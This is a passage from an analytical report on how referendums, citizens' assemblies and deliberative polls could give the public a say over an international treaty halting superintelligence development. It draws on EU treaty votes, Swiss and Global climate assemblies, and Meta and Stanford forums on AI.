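Slovakia's result counted only if half the electorate voted, and turnout exceeded that threshold by two percentage points. Under such a rule, opponents can do better by staying at home than by voting no. The order of the votes also helped the yes side, because two of the most sceptical countries, Estonia and Latvia, voted last, when a no would have meant their neighbours joining without them.

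Governments can hold referenda much faster. In 2015 the Greek government gave voters eight days' notice of a referendum on the bailout terms that the EU and the International Monetary Fund had set. This left little time to explain the proposal, which the creditors let lapse before the vote. On 5 July, 61 percent voted no, but about a week later the government accepted terms at least as harsh.

### Do voters answer the question?

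Some political scientists think people use referendums on treaties to reward or punish their government. Mark Franklin, Michael Marsh and Lauren McLaren argued this in 1994 about the Danish, French and Irish votes on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU. If they are right, a French referendum on the halt treaty would mostly measure how voters felt about their president.

Later research on Ireland mostly points the other way. Garry, Marsh and Sinnott (2005) found that opinions about Europe predicted people's votes in both Nice referendums better than satisfaction with the government did, especially in the second, when the campaign was more intense. In *Explaining the outcome of rejected referendums*, a research note for the Irish parliament, Lynch (2018) reviewed eight defeated proposals and found that distrust of politicians explained only a small part of the no vote. People who voted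 no on Nice and Lisbon were significantly more likely to think that Ireland should do all it could to protect its independence.

Government popularity can still affect a close referendum. After the French vote in 2005, 18 percent of no voters told a European Commission survey that they opposed the president, the government or certain parties, while 31 percent feared for jobs. The no side won by about 55 to 45 percent, so that 18 percent could have been enough to change the result.

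Ignorance may be a bigger problem than resentment. Just before Ireland's first vote on the Treaty of Nice, only 36 percent of people there said they understood some or all of the issues, compared with 64 percent before the second. People who don't understand a treaty have a sensible reason to vote no, since they know roughly how things work now. Lynch cites a study of 23 referendum campaigns in 14 jurisdictions, which found that opinion moved nearly twice as much as it does in elections, usually against the proposal. Opponents often need only raise doubts about what the proposal would do.

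In 2011, Irish voters rejected an amendment giving parliament power to investigate matters of public importance, even though surveys found that 74 percent of people liked the idea. Critics had called the government's specific proposal a power grab. Of those who voted no, 57 percent still said they supported the principle. An AI treaty could lose support in the same way, because many people might favor international control of superintelligence until they read about inspectors who can track researchers and a council that answers to two governments.

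The wording of the question could decide which side benefits from voters' doubts. Opponents of a ban could raise doubts about the inspectors if voters had to approve the ban, while supporters could raise doubts about superintelligence if voters had to approve building it. Under the October 2025 statement, a prohibition would stay until there is public buy-in, so the ban's supporters would have that advantage once it was in place.

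### When a government asks again

Critics of the Irish votes complain that a referendum isn't a real choice if the government can repeat it until it wins. Ireland voted again on both the Nice and Lisbon treaties within 16 months of rejecting them. Denmark rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and approved it 11 months later. Neither government held another vote on a treaty after voters had approved it.

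The best reply is that voters won concessions by voting no. The Irish Times' *Voting for Europe* describes how the second Nice proposal barred Ireland from joining an EU defence policy without another constitutional amendment. Before the second Lisbon vote, Ireland received guarantees on taxation, neutrality and the right to life. Denmark got exemptions from the common currency and defence policy, among other areas. A first no can be part of a negotiation, and voters could not negotiate this way if the first result were final.

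The government also doesn't seem to have worn its opponents down over Nice. The no vote rose slightly between the two referendums, from 529,478 to 534,887, while the yes vote doubled from 453,461 to 906,317. Most of the new yes votes came from people who had not voted the first time. Over Lisbon, however, the no vote fell by almost a third, from about 862,000 to 595,000. The guarantees may have persuaded some no voters, but the financial crisis had also hit Ireland hard between the votes, and campaigners warned that the country needed the EU's support.

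Parliaments can approve much of what voters rejected without holding another referendum, which is worse than asking them again. After French and Dutch voters rejected the EU constitution, EU governments abandoned it and put much of its substance into the Lisbon Treaty. The French and Dutch parliaments approved that treaty in 2008 without a referendum.

Fairness would require letting voters reconsider a yes to an AI treaty as well as a no, perhaps through a referendum whenever a sunset clause came due. The government need not initiate the second vote, since Switzerland's 2002 vote began with a petition. But that vote came 16 years after the first, and if the shorter AI forecasts are right, a country that rejected a halt would not have that long to change its mind.

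### A vote of the whole world

Published proposals for a global referendum on AI are few and lack detail. A petition called *We Did Not Consent* asks for "referendum-style processes" on whether to develop AGI, alongside hearings and citizen juries. A personal website, *Should we build ASI*, describes a hypothetical worldwide vote between forgoing superintelligence and accepting a 90 percent chance of utopia and a 10 percent chance of extinction. The most developed idea is in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, where the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes combining citizens' assemblies with local referendums where possible.

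The US, India and China, with about two-fifths of the world's people, have no provision for a national referendum and have never held one. Americans came closest to a national vote on a question of comparable weight in the 1930s, when Representative Louis Ludlow proposed a constitutional amendment to require one before the US went to war, unless an enemy attacked first. In January 1938 the House voted 209 to 188 against debating it. An amendment today would need two-thirds of both houses and the approval of 38 states. Germany's constitution allows national votes only in very narrow cases, and Japan's only on constitutional amendments. Neither country has held one since the Second World War.

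Many countries hold referendums that aren't free. In 2002 the Iraqi government announced that all 11.4 million registered voters had voted to give Saddam Hussein another term. Russia's vote in 2020, which let Vladimir Putin stay in office until 2036, lasted a week, and independent statisticians found signs of millions of false votes. Voters in Belarus, Iran, Egypt or North Korea could not campaign freely either, nor could voters in China if their government held a referendum. Authoritarian governments sometimes lose, as Augusto Pinochet did in Chile in 1988. But he allowed the opposition to campaign on television and count votes independently, and few authoritarian governments would do the same for a vote about AI.

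India's 2024 general election is the best guide to the logistics. About 642 million of the country's 968 million registered voters took part. Officials ran more than a million polling stations with some 15 million staff and security personnel, and rules required a station within two kilometres of every voter. The election commission announced the schedule on 16 March, and people voted in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June so that security forces could move between regions. The commission banned exit polls and released no results until voting ended, and officials counted the votes on 4 June.

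The world has roughly 5.8 billion adults. At India's ratios of polling stations and staff to voters, a worldwide vote would need about 6 million stations and 90 million staff. Most countries already have them because they hold elections, so a vote on one question could take place within a few months wherever a government cooperated. Eritrea has not held a national election since independence in 1993, and wars would prevent voting in parts of several other countries. Hundreds of millions of people also have no official proof of identity.

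Even writing a good question would be hard. US voters regularly decide on state laws, yet the titles of 2026 ballot measures require an average of 17 years of education to read, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *2026 Ballot Measures Are Written at a Graduate-School Reading Level* (2026). A global question would also have to mean the same thing in hundreds of languages, and "superintelligence" has no settled definition in English.

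The EU has tried a much smaller form of cross-border direct democracy. Since 2012, a million citizens from at least seven EU countries have been able to ask the European Commission to consider a law. O'Sullivan reports in *Why EU direct democracy has struggled to take off* that only 14 of 125 registered initiatives reached the threshold, largely because campaigning in many languages is expensive and national media pay little attention. Even a successful initiative doesn't lead to a public vote, and the Commission can decline to act on it. Since campaigns have trouble crossing borders even within one of the world's most integrated regions, a worldwide campaign would depend heavily on governments and technology companies to reach voters, and both have interests in the result.

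### Counting the votes

The result of a worldwide referendum depends on the counting rule. Organizers could require a majority of all voters or a majority in every country. Requiring both would add nothing, because winning every country guarantees an overall majority. A useful combination, modeled on Switzerland's, would require an overall majority and a majority in most countries.

Suppose the world consisted of three countries, with 60 million, 30 million and 10 million voters, and everyone voted. The next table shows three possible results.

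| Yes vote in the large, middle and small country | Total yes | One worldwide majority | Overall majority and most countries | Majority in every country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70%, 40%, 40% | 58 million | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 55%, 60%, 45% | 55.5 million | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 30%, 70%, 80% | 47 million | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In the first set of votes, a single worldwide majority would let the large country impose the treaty on two countries that rejected it. In the second, requiring every country's agreement would let 5.5 million people in the small country overrule 51 million yes voters elsewhere. Under that rule, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, could block a treaty for the rest of the world. In the third, the yes side wins two of the three countries but loses the overall vote, so counting only countries would pass a treaty that most voters opposed.

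Four countries held referendums on the EU constitution in 2005. Spain and Luxembourg voted yes, while France and the Netherlands voted no. About 26.7 million people voted yes and 22.7 million voted no, so the constitution won 54 percent of the combined vote. It still failed because every member state had to agree.

In a similar choice this August, Missouri voters rejected a proposed amendment that would have required citizens' constitutional initiatives to win a majority in every congressional district, as Edwards reports in *Voters approve two measures to expand the initiative and referendum process*.

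Unfree votes would distort the result most if all votes worldwide were counted together. China has about 1.1 billion adults. If its government reported that all of them had voted yes, the yes side would need only about 38 percent of the other 4.7 billion to win. If it reported a unanimous no, the yes side would need 62 percent. Under the Swiss rule, false results from China could still swing the overall majority, though not the count of countries. Excluding unfree countries would solve this, but it would also exclude most of the people in whose name the vote was held.

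The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas suggested another arrangement for the EU, in which every member state would vote on the same day and a proposal would need a majority of both states and citizens to pass. It would then bind only the countries whose own voters had approved it. This would protect countries in the minority well, and it would suit a project to build AI, like Forethought's, which can work without every country. Under a halt, however, AI developers could move to a country that had voted no. Supporters of the halt treaty would have to enforce it there anyway, and the referendum would make the coercion more visible because that country's people had just voted against the treaty.

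### AI on the ballot

No country has held a national referendum on advanced AI. The votes so far have been local, and nearly all concerned data centres. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided by about two to one that officials must get their permission before approving future data centres, according to Common Dreams' *Small Wisconsin City Overwhelmingly Passes First-of-Its-Kind Measure*. On 3 November, at least 38 American jurisdictions voted on data centres and at least six banned them, according to KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026). In Harwood, North Dakota, 75 percent of voters opposed restrictions.

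These data centre measures were fairly far from a vote on AI, although the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* calls them the closest AI came to being on the ballot this year. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and a town that refuses a data centre moves the chips elsewhere without affecting what anyone trains on them.

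Attempts to regulate AI companies by ballot initiative in California ended before anyone voted. Alexander Oldham, who had no political experience, filed two initiatives to create state watchdogs over AI developers. He told Politico he had only wanted to raise awareness. After OpenAI asked a state regulator to investigate his connections to the industry, he withdrew both in February and blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had proposed an initiative on children's use of chatbots, then merged it with a stricter one from the campaign group Common Sense Media. The combined measure needed 546,651 signatures and did not appear on the November ballot.

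Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative* (2026) reports that in 2020 companies such as Uber and DoorDash spent $200 million on a successful ballot measure that exempted them from a California employment law. AI companies have much more money and much more at stake. In a referendum on a halt, they would also own some of the tools voters used to look up the arguments.

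Nuclear energy has faced referenda, so Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) go too far in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* when they write that very few, if any, transformative technologies, including nuclear energy, ever did. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 percent to 49.5 percent against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. The Swiss may vote on lifting their ban on new nuclear plants as early as February 2027.

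The closest American precedent for a vote on an AI halt is the campaign for a nuclear freeze. In 1982 ten states asked voters whether the US and the Soviet Union should agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and voters in nine said yes. These votes were advisory, and the policy scholar David Merriman describes advisory referenda as "a kind of opinion poll" (CBS News, *Illinois ballots will include several advisory referenda*, 2026). The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it, and the two governments never agreed to a freeze. Supporters of an AI halt could campaign for similar state votes in 2028 without amending the US Constitution.

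Bloomington, Indiana, came closest to writing a referendum on superintelligence into law. On 4 November its city council voted 7 to 0 to ban the distribution of superintelligence in the city. The original proposal would have let the ban end only if 95 percent of eligible voters agreed, but the council removed that clause, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). RedState's opinion piece *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI* (2026) treats the clause as still in force, but the local report is more likely to be right because it describes the amendment.

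The 95 percent rule would have made "strong public buy-in" impossible in practice. Malta's turnout of 91 percent in 2003 would have fallen short even if every voter had said yes. RedState also points out that Indiana cities need the state legislature's permission to hold such a vote. Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026) reports that on 19 November the mayor announced she would veto the ordinance because it did not explain how the city would identify violations and might require the city to monitor private digital activity.

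### Referendums and the four questions

A national referendum covers the adult citizens of one country, and usually between a third and nine-tenths of them vote. Kenya's constitutional referenda in 2005 and 2010 were free enough, and the government lost the first. Kenyans could therefore plausibly vote on a treaty if their parliament chose to ask them, but they could not vote on whether the US or China joined.

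National law determines whether a referendum result is binding. The Swiss and Irish constitutions reserve decisions on certain treaties for voters, and the government cannot ratify one that voters reject. The Dutch government could, and did so after 61 percent of voters rejected an EU agreement with Ukraine in 2016. It first obtained a declaration limiting what the agreement promised, and after ratifying, it abolished the law that had allowed the vote. A yes vote usually binds a government less than a no vote, since it permits ratification without always requiring it.

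If a treaty text existed, countries with referendum laws could vote on it within three to fifteen months. They would meet the two-year deadline only if governments agreed on the text by early 2028. A worldwide vote by that deadline is impossible. By the end of 2031, several dozen democracies could have voted on a treaty, and American states could have held advisory votes. Over twenty years, the US and India could in principle change their constitutions to allow a national vote, but free votes in China and Russia would require a different kind of government.

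Referendums give the public its clearest chance to refuse. Norwegians rejected membership of the European Community in 1972 and of the EU in 1994, and Norway is still outside. Voters can also withdraw consent. The British voted by 67 percent to stay in the European Community in 1975 and by 52 percent to leave the EU in 2016, and the country left three years and seven months later. A halt treaty could build in a similar delay by requiring members to win a referendum before withdrawing. A government could then not give three months' notice and start a prohibited training run without first campaigning in public for months. But this safeguard would work only in countries where the government could lose the vote.

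## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Each vote in a referendum counts for so little that most voters have no good reason to spend weeks studying a treaty. A citizens' assembly asks far fewer people and gives them much more time. Its organizers choose a group by lot to resemble a population, let the members question experts, and ask them for recommendations. Ancient Athens filled its council of 500 by lot, and many countries still pick juries that way. A deliberative poll also selects participants by lot, but instead of asking for recommendations, it surveys them before and after they receive balanced information and discuss the question.

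### Drawing the members

*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) is the organizers' full account of the lottery for a 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland. (EPFL is a technical university in Lausanne.) The Federal Statistical Office gave the organizers 7,000 random addresses. Of the people they wrote to, 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend for four days. The organizers drew 40 members from the 177.

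A simple draw would have produced a group as unrepresentative as the volunteers, about half of whom had been to university, so the organizers stratified the draw. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, and set each volunteer's chance of selection so that the group would come close to all of them. Graduates got 15 of the 40 seats. About 17 percent of the graduates who volunteered were selected, compared with 28 percent of the other volunteers.

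Stratification balances only the traits that organizers ask about. People who will give up two weekends to discuss AI probably care about it more than their neighbours, and weighting by age or schooling doesn't change that. The method is also imprecise in small groups. The canton of Jura got eight seats and Neuchâtel three, although Neuchâtel has more than twice as many people. People who placed themselves on the right made up 11 percent of questionnaire respondents, 7 percent of volunteers and 8 percent of members.

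Nobody has a list of the world's addresses, so the organizers of global assemblies choose places by lottery before they choose people. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 assembly did this. The organizers drew points on the map, and a community organisation near each point recruited possible members. A second lottery selected a group that roughly matched the world's population in geography, income, age, gender, education and attitudes to climate change. The local organisations also translated for the members and supplied computers and internet connections.

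Some "assemblies" are not chosen by lottery. According to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, a 99-person "stakeholder assembly" met in Edinburgh this spring and recommended a standing citizens' assembly on AI for the UK. Its members came from government, the health service, finance, universities and civil society, and included some members of the public.

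### Recommendations or measurements

The Swiss members met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first day, a researcher explained how AI works, and two members of the national parliament discussed regulation with them. On the second day, they heard more experts and sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the third, they cut these to five issues. On the last day, they wrote proposals, edited the wording together on a large screen, and voted when they could not keep everything. Their 20 proposals include a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical practice, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans.

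International control of AI was not among the five issues, although 63 percent of questionnaire respondents were very concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The proposals are not binding, and the organizers call them a working basis for academic, institutional and political reflection. The organizers name two funders, the EPFL AI Center itself and the Swiss foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, but do not give the cost.

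James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, designed the deliberative poll to estimate what a whole public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the version his laboratory now runs online. A polling firm surveys a large sample and invites some respondents to a weekend of discussion. An advisory committee checks the briefing materials, which give arguments for and against each proposal. Participants talk in small groups by video, while software manages the queue to speak, prompts quiet members and intervenes if someone is abusive. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Afterwards, participants answer the survey again. They write no recommendations and don't have to reach a consensus.

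Opinions can also change because of something in the news, so a control group answers both surveys without taking part in the discussion. If support for a proposal rises by ten points among participants and by three in the control group, the discussion probably accounts for the other seven. In 2023 Stanford drew both groups from people who had said they were interested in attending, which makes the comparison fairer. But 39 percent of those invited to deliberate did so, while 74 percent of the control group finished, so the two groups may have differed in persistence.

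### Two assemblies for the whole world

The first global assembly, in 2021, dealt with climate change. According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, 100 members met online for 68 hours between 7 October and 18 December. They worked mostly in groups of four to six with a facilitator. According to the Global Assembly's guide for facilitators, more than 50 staff supported the assembly and only two members dropped out.

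*Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021) reports that members read their declaration aloud at COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. They did so on 1 November, less than four weeks after the assembly began and almost seven weeks before it finished. They called on governments to limit warming to 1.5°C, which governments had already accepted as a goal in the Paris Agreement. The summit had no duty to respond.

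John Dryzek, one of the theorists who first suggested a global assembly, calls the Global Assembly a historical landmark in his foreword to the evaluation by Curato and colleagues, but he also lists its faults. Some members thought their task was to learn rather than to deliberate. Some had poor internet access, some lived in war zones or areas of high crime, and everyone depended on English as the common language. The proceedings included few real challenges to mainstream ideas about sustainability. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so the evaluation is partly an insider's, though it is not flattering. People Powered's *Evaluation of the Global Assembly* concludes that stronger links to policymaking are needed.

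A coalition of governments and civil society groups held another global assembly this year, on how to feed everyone while tackling climate change. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) describes the design. The organizers drew locations in September 2025 and finalized the 105 members in early January. The members met online for 14 three-hour sessions between 17 January and 14 March, a total of 42 hours, which is less than two-thirds of the time the 2021 members had. Local groups also ran community assemblies on the subject. It is too early to judge what governments will do with the recommendations.

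The coalition weighted its draw by population but slightly overrepresented regions that climate change threatens, which was a defensible but political choice. Organizers of an AI assembly would have to decide whether to give extra seats to, for example, countries with no AI industry, and either decision would tilt the result a little.

### How far opinions moved in the Stanford polls

Meta has organized several deliberative polls with Stanford, called Community Forums. The first, in December 2022, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. That forum is the best evidence that deliberative polling can work in many countries and languages at once.

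The next forum, over a weekend in October 2023, was about how chatbots should behave. Meta chose the four countries (Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States), and 1,545 participants considered 38 proposals. The table gives the percentage who agreed with a few of the proposals before and after the discussion, without subtracting any change in the control group.

| Statement | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
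| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots should use a person's past conversations even without telling them | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Chatbots should disclose that they are bots in every reply | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
| Chatbots should draw on international organisations' views even where these conflict with local or national ones | 70 → 62 | 65 → 63 | 47 → 55 | 52 → 55 |
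| AI has a positive impact | 78 → 82 | 56 → 61 | 66 → 75 | 50 → 54 |

Participants in all four countries turned against the secret use of their conversations. They also lost interest in constant reminders, probably because they had thought about how annoying these would be. The question about international organisations is the closest any of these came to the subject of international authority, and Brazilians and Spaniards moved in opposite directions on it. The fall in Brazil was statistically significant by Chang and colleagues' test, but the rise in Spain was not.

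Meta's 2024 forum was about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Its 2025 forum, with 319 Americans, covered AI glasses. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), opposition to glasses that decide for themselves what to record rose from 55 to 73 percent, and support for having no rules on using the glasses in public fell from 36 to 24 percent. Support for letting governments decide how people may use them in public rose from 32 to 39 percent, while opposition fell only from 49 to 46 percent. Most of that gain matches a drop in the share with no opinion, and the average rating hardly changed. A rise in support after a deliberative poll therefore does not always mean that opponents changed their minds.

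In all nine countries that the forums covered between 2023 and 2025, more participants saw AI as positive after the discussion. The share rose by about 12 points in India, Nigeria and Turkey but by only one point in South Africa. Participants in the Swiss assembly also came to view AI more favourably. In a separate deliberative poll summarized by Stanford's CDDRL, a centre for research on democracy, participants were more willing to see AI used after learning about its applications in refugee placement, welfare-to-work programmes and parole.

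People may fear AI less once they understand it, or briefings about useful products may leave a good impression. These polls can't show which explanation is right, because their questions covered how AI should be used, not whether anyone should build superintelligence or who should control it. A briefing on the risk of extinction could easily move opinion the other way.

The results can also go out of date. Before the 2023 discussion, 50 percent of the American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. Before the 2025 discussion, 38 percent did, and the discussion raised that to 47 percent. Different people took part each time, so some of the gap may be due to chance. But two years of experience with AI appear to have changed American opinion at least as much as a forum did.

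Also in November 2025, Stanford ran a joint forum for six companies: Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, in the US and India, favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks. They were more cautious about using agents in medicine and finance, but were open to it with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalizes an action. Stanford planned another forum with more companies for later in 2026.

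The companies did not promise to follow the results. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the purpose as gathering public feedback to complement what the company hears from experts and others, so its forums were consultative.

### When governments act on the result

South Korea has come closest to letting such a group decide. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on stopping two half-built nuclear reactors. In 2017 his government suspended the work, appointed a committee to run a public deliberation and promised to respect the outcome. The committee took about three months, and its 471 participants studied the question for about one of them. At first 37 percent of the participants wanted to finish the reactors, 28 percent wanted to scrap them and 36 percent were undecided. At the end 59.5 percent voted to finish them, and Moon accepted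 the result.

The reactor case is a promising model for AI because the government paused a dangerous and expensive technology before asking the public about it. But the state owned the company building the reactors, and nobody else was racing to finish them. A government that paused AI in one country for three months would have less control over the outcome.

Since 2017, Mongolian law has required parliament to hold a deliberative poll before it amends the constitution. The first poll had 669 citizen participants. Legislators are free to vote against a poll's findings.

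French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but the government dropped or weakened many of them. The convention worked for about nine months and cost more than €5 million, and its members rated the government's response about 3 out of 10 on average. Britain's 2020 climate assembly, which had 108 members and met over six weekends, cost about £520,000. A global assembly would probably cost more per member because it needs interpreters and local hosts in dozens of countries, but the total would be small for any government that wanted one.

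### Plans for a global assembly on AI

In 2024 Connected by Data, a British nonprofit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, held workshops with other groups on what a global assembly could do about AI. That September, Tim Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* set out the options. Organizers could hold an independent global assembly on AI, much like the climate assembly, or have citizens review the work of AI summits and scientific reports. They could also hold a series of local dialogues around the world, run an online process in which software gathers and sorts large numbers of opinions, or add AI to the agenda of assemblies on other subjects.

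Of these options, a citizens' review comes closest to authorization because it could be tied to a real decision. Governments negotiating a halt could give the draft treaty to an assembly before opening it for signature, then explain publicly which of the assembly's objections they accepted. An independent assembly would have more freedom to choose its subject but might have nobody to deliver its conclusions to.

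In *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (March 2025), Patel and Wilson expected deliberations on AI to begin in early 2026. Both were involved in setting up a permanent global assembly backed by Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. The transnational assembly that met in early 2026 was about food.

The newest proposal is a "citizens' track" on AI governance, set out in a white paper published on 6 July 2026, the day the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, by Tim Davies and three colleagues, asks governments to create "docking points" in the official process, where they would hear, consider and engage with evidence from public deliberations. Funders would pay for community assemblies and for the institutions that link them to global meetings. The idea follows a similar track for climate talks, which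 began at the COP30 summit in 2025.

The supporters have also collected over 80 cases of public participation on AI from the past five years. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), more than 200,000 people from over 95 countries took part. That is about one person in 40,000 worldwide, and the cases include many kinds of exercise besides assemblies chosen by lot.

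By the end of July, the next steps had no dedicated budget, Davies wrote for Connected by Data (2026). He still hoped that hundreds of community assemblies would feed into the next Global Dialogue. That Dialogue may also be the last, so a citizens' track tied to it could soon have no forum to feed into.

People sympathetic to the project have doubts too. Connected by Data recorded that at the project's first workshop, which more than 50 people attended, some objected that the word "citizen" can exclude migrants and refugees. Others worried that UN processes open to all "stakeholders" mostly empower those with money and specialist knowledge.

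### A hundred people for eight billion

The usual margin of error for a random sample is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who hold a view and n is the sample size. If half of an assembly's 100 members agree with something, the margin is about 10 percentage points. The size of the population makes almost no difference, so 100 people can represent eight billion about as well as they can represent one million.

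If 60 of the 100 backed a halt, the share of the world's people who would back it after the same process could plausibly be from 50 to 70 percent. If 80 backed it, we could be fairly confident that a majority of the world's people would too. Narrowing the margin of error to three points would take about 1,070 people, far fewer than Meta brought together in 2022.

Real assemblies do worse than the formula suggests, because it assumes that everyone drawn agrees to come and that members decide independently. In Switzerland only 2.5 percent of the people who got a letter volunteered, and in Meta's 2023 forum 9 percent of those surveyed at the start took part. Members also influence one another during discussion, as intended. If one forceful speaker persuades the other five people in a group, their six votes provide less information than six independent opinions would.

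Small countries would often have no members in a global assembly. Kenya has about 0.7 percent of the world's people, so a draw of 100 weighted by population would include no Kenyans about half the time. The computer scientist in Nairobi, as one of roughly 5.8 billion adults, would have a one in 58 million chance of a seat.

Defenders can reply that a group weighing reasons needs a wide range of experience more than precise percentages. This is fair if the assembly only gives advice, but less so if a government wants to claim that 55 of 100 members authorized a treaty. Organizers could run three or four assemblies at the same time with the same materials. If all reached the same conclusion, the result would probably not be due to chance, although a bias in the materials would affect all of them.

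### Who sets the agenda

An expert committee chose the Global Assembly's question, which was how humanity could address the climate crisis fairly and effectively. Meta's 2023 forum asked what principles should guide chatbots' engagement with users, which left little room to answer that a company shouldn't release them. The forum for six companies asked, among other things, where users see the most value in AI agents, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. The companies' questions are reasonable for designing a product, but a company that asked the same kind of question about superintelligence would already have decided the main issue, which is whether to release it.

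Control over the evidence can be subtler. The Swiss members chose their own issues, but Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which organized and helped to fund the assembly, introduced them to AI on the first day and spoke again on the second. Among other things, they proposed lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. There is nothing wrong with wanting money for research, and members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could not know what they would have proposed after a different introduction.

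Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned deliberations of their own, which *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's forums and Anthropic's exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project as promising first steps, and proposes a scale for how democratic decisions about AI are.

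The best protection is to let opponents share control. In South Korea, supporters and critics of the reactors each wrote part of the briefing book. For an AI halt, Scher and colleagues could write the case for their treaty, an AI company could write the case against it, and members could call further witnesses. This would be harder than in Korea because the experts disagree about whether the main danger exists, and giving both sides equal space already implies a view of how likely it is.

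### Deferring to strangers

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to giving assemblies the power to decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that members may resemble the public when they arrive, but learning and discussion are meant to change their views. The better the process works, the less members may think like the public by the end. If their decision were binding, everyone else would have to accept it without having been persuaded and without any way to remove those who made it, which Lafont calls blind deference.

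The gap can be large. In Korea, support for finishing the reactors rose by 23 points among people who had studied the subject for a month, which millions of others had not done. At the global level, the scientist in Nairobi would have to defer to a hundred strangers, most of whom have never been to Kenya.

Defenders of assemblies reply that people already defer to judges and central bankers. Lafont can answer that elected legislators oversee those officials and that voters can replace the legislators. Landemore, who has proposed a three-tier plan for public decisions on AI, argues in *Open Democracy* (2020) that a lottery treats people as equals because everyone has the same chance of a seat, whereas elections favour the wealthy and well connected. This argument works better in a small country with frequent assemblies than for the whole world, where almost nobody would ever win a seat.

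The more convincing reply is to let the assembly advise and the public decide, which Lafont accepts. Ireland did this on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalizing it, and 66 percent of voters agreed in 2018 to remove the constitutional ban. But voters do not always follow an assembly's advice. A later Irish assembly recommended changing what the constitution says about the family and women's work in the home. The government departed from the assembly's wording, and in March 2024 voters rejected its two amendments by 68 and 74 percent. In Ontario in 2007, 63 percent voted against the electoral system that a citizens' assembly had proposed. These defeats are good evidence that voters do not defer blindly to assemblies, but in such a system the authorization comes from the referendum.

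### Global or local

Stefaan Verhulst, a data governance researcher, and Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, think local assemblies work better than a global one. Members of a local assembly can meet in person, speak one language, and send their recommendations to a city council that has the power to adopt them. Local authorities can also influence much of the AI that people encounter, such as in schools, hospitals and policing.

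Superintelligence isn't a local issue, and Bloomington's attempt to ban it suggests as much. Hundreds of local assemblies could help treaty negotiators understand what people in different places would accept, but only if the assemblies answered the same questions. If one discusses exam cheating and another discusses inspections of data centres, negotiators can't combine the results. Davies is considering a multilingual standard for describing such processes and their outputs, which would make them easier to compare.

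### Assemblies, polls and the four questions

A global assembly can include people whom other mechanisms miss. Its Chinese members speak for themselves, whereas under a treaty or in the General Assembly the Chinese government speaks for everyone in China. Workers from China, India and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were among those who read out the 2021 declaration in Glasgow. Members may not speak freely, however, if their government has a strong opinion about the subject. Only about a hundred people take part, and most of the people they speak for have never heard of the assembly.

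An assembly or deliberative poll binds no one unless a government promises beforehand to follow its result, as South Korea's did, or a law gives it some role, as in Mongolia. A halt treaty could give an assembly a modest role of this kind by requiring the council to answer the assembly's recommendations in writing within a fixed time. The council could still reject them, but it would have to do so openly.

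Both methods are fast enough for the two-year deadline. The food assembly took six months from the lottery for locations to its last session, and South Korea's deliberation took three months. A global assembly could review a draft treaty well before the end of 2028 if somebody paid for it and governments agreed to receive the result, but neither has happened yet. By the end of 2031, governments could have put each new draft before a different group, and over twenty years a permanent assembly with rotating members could become a familiar part of international negotiations.

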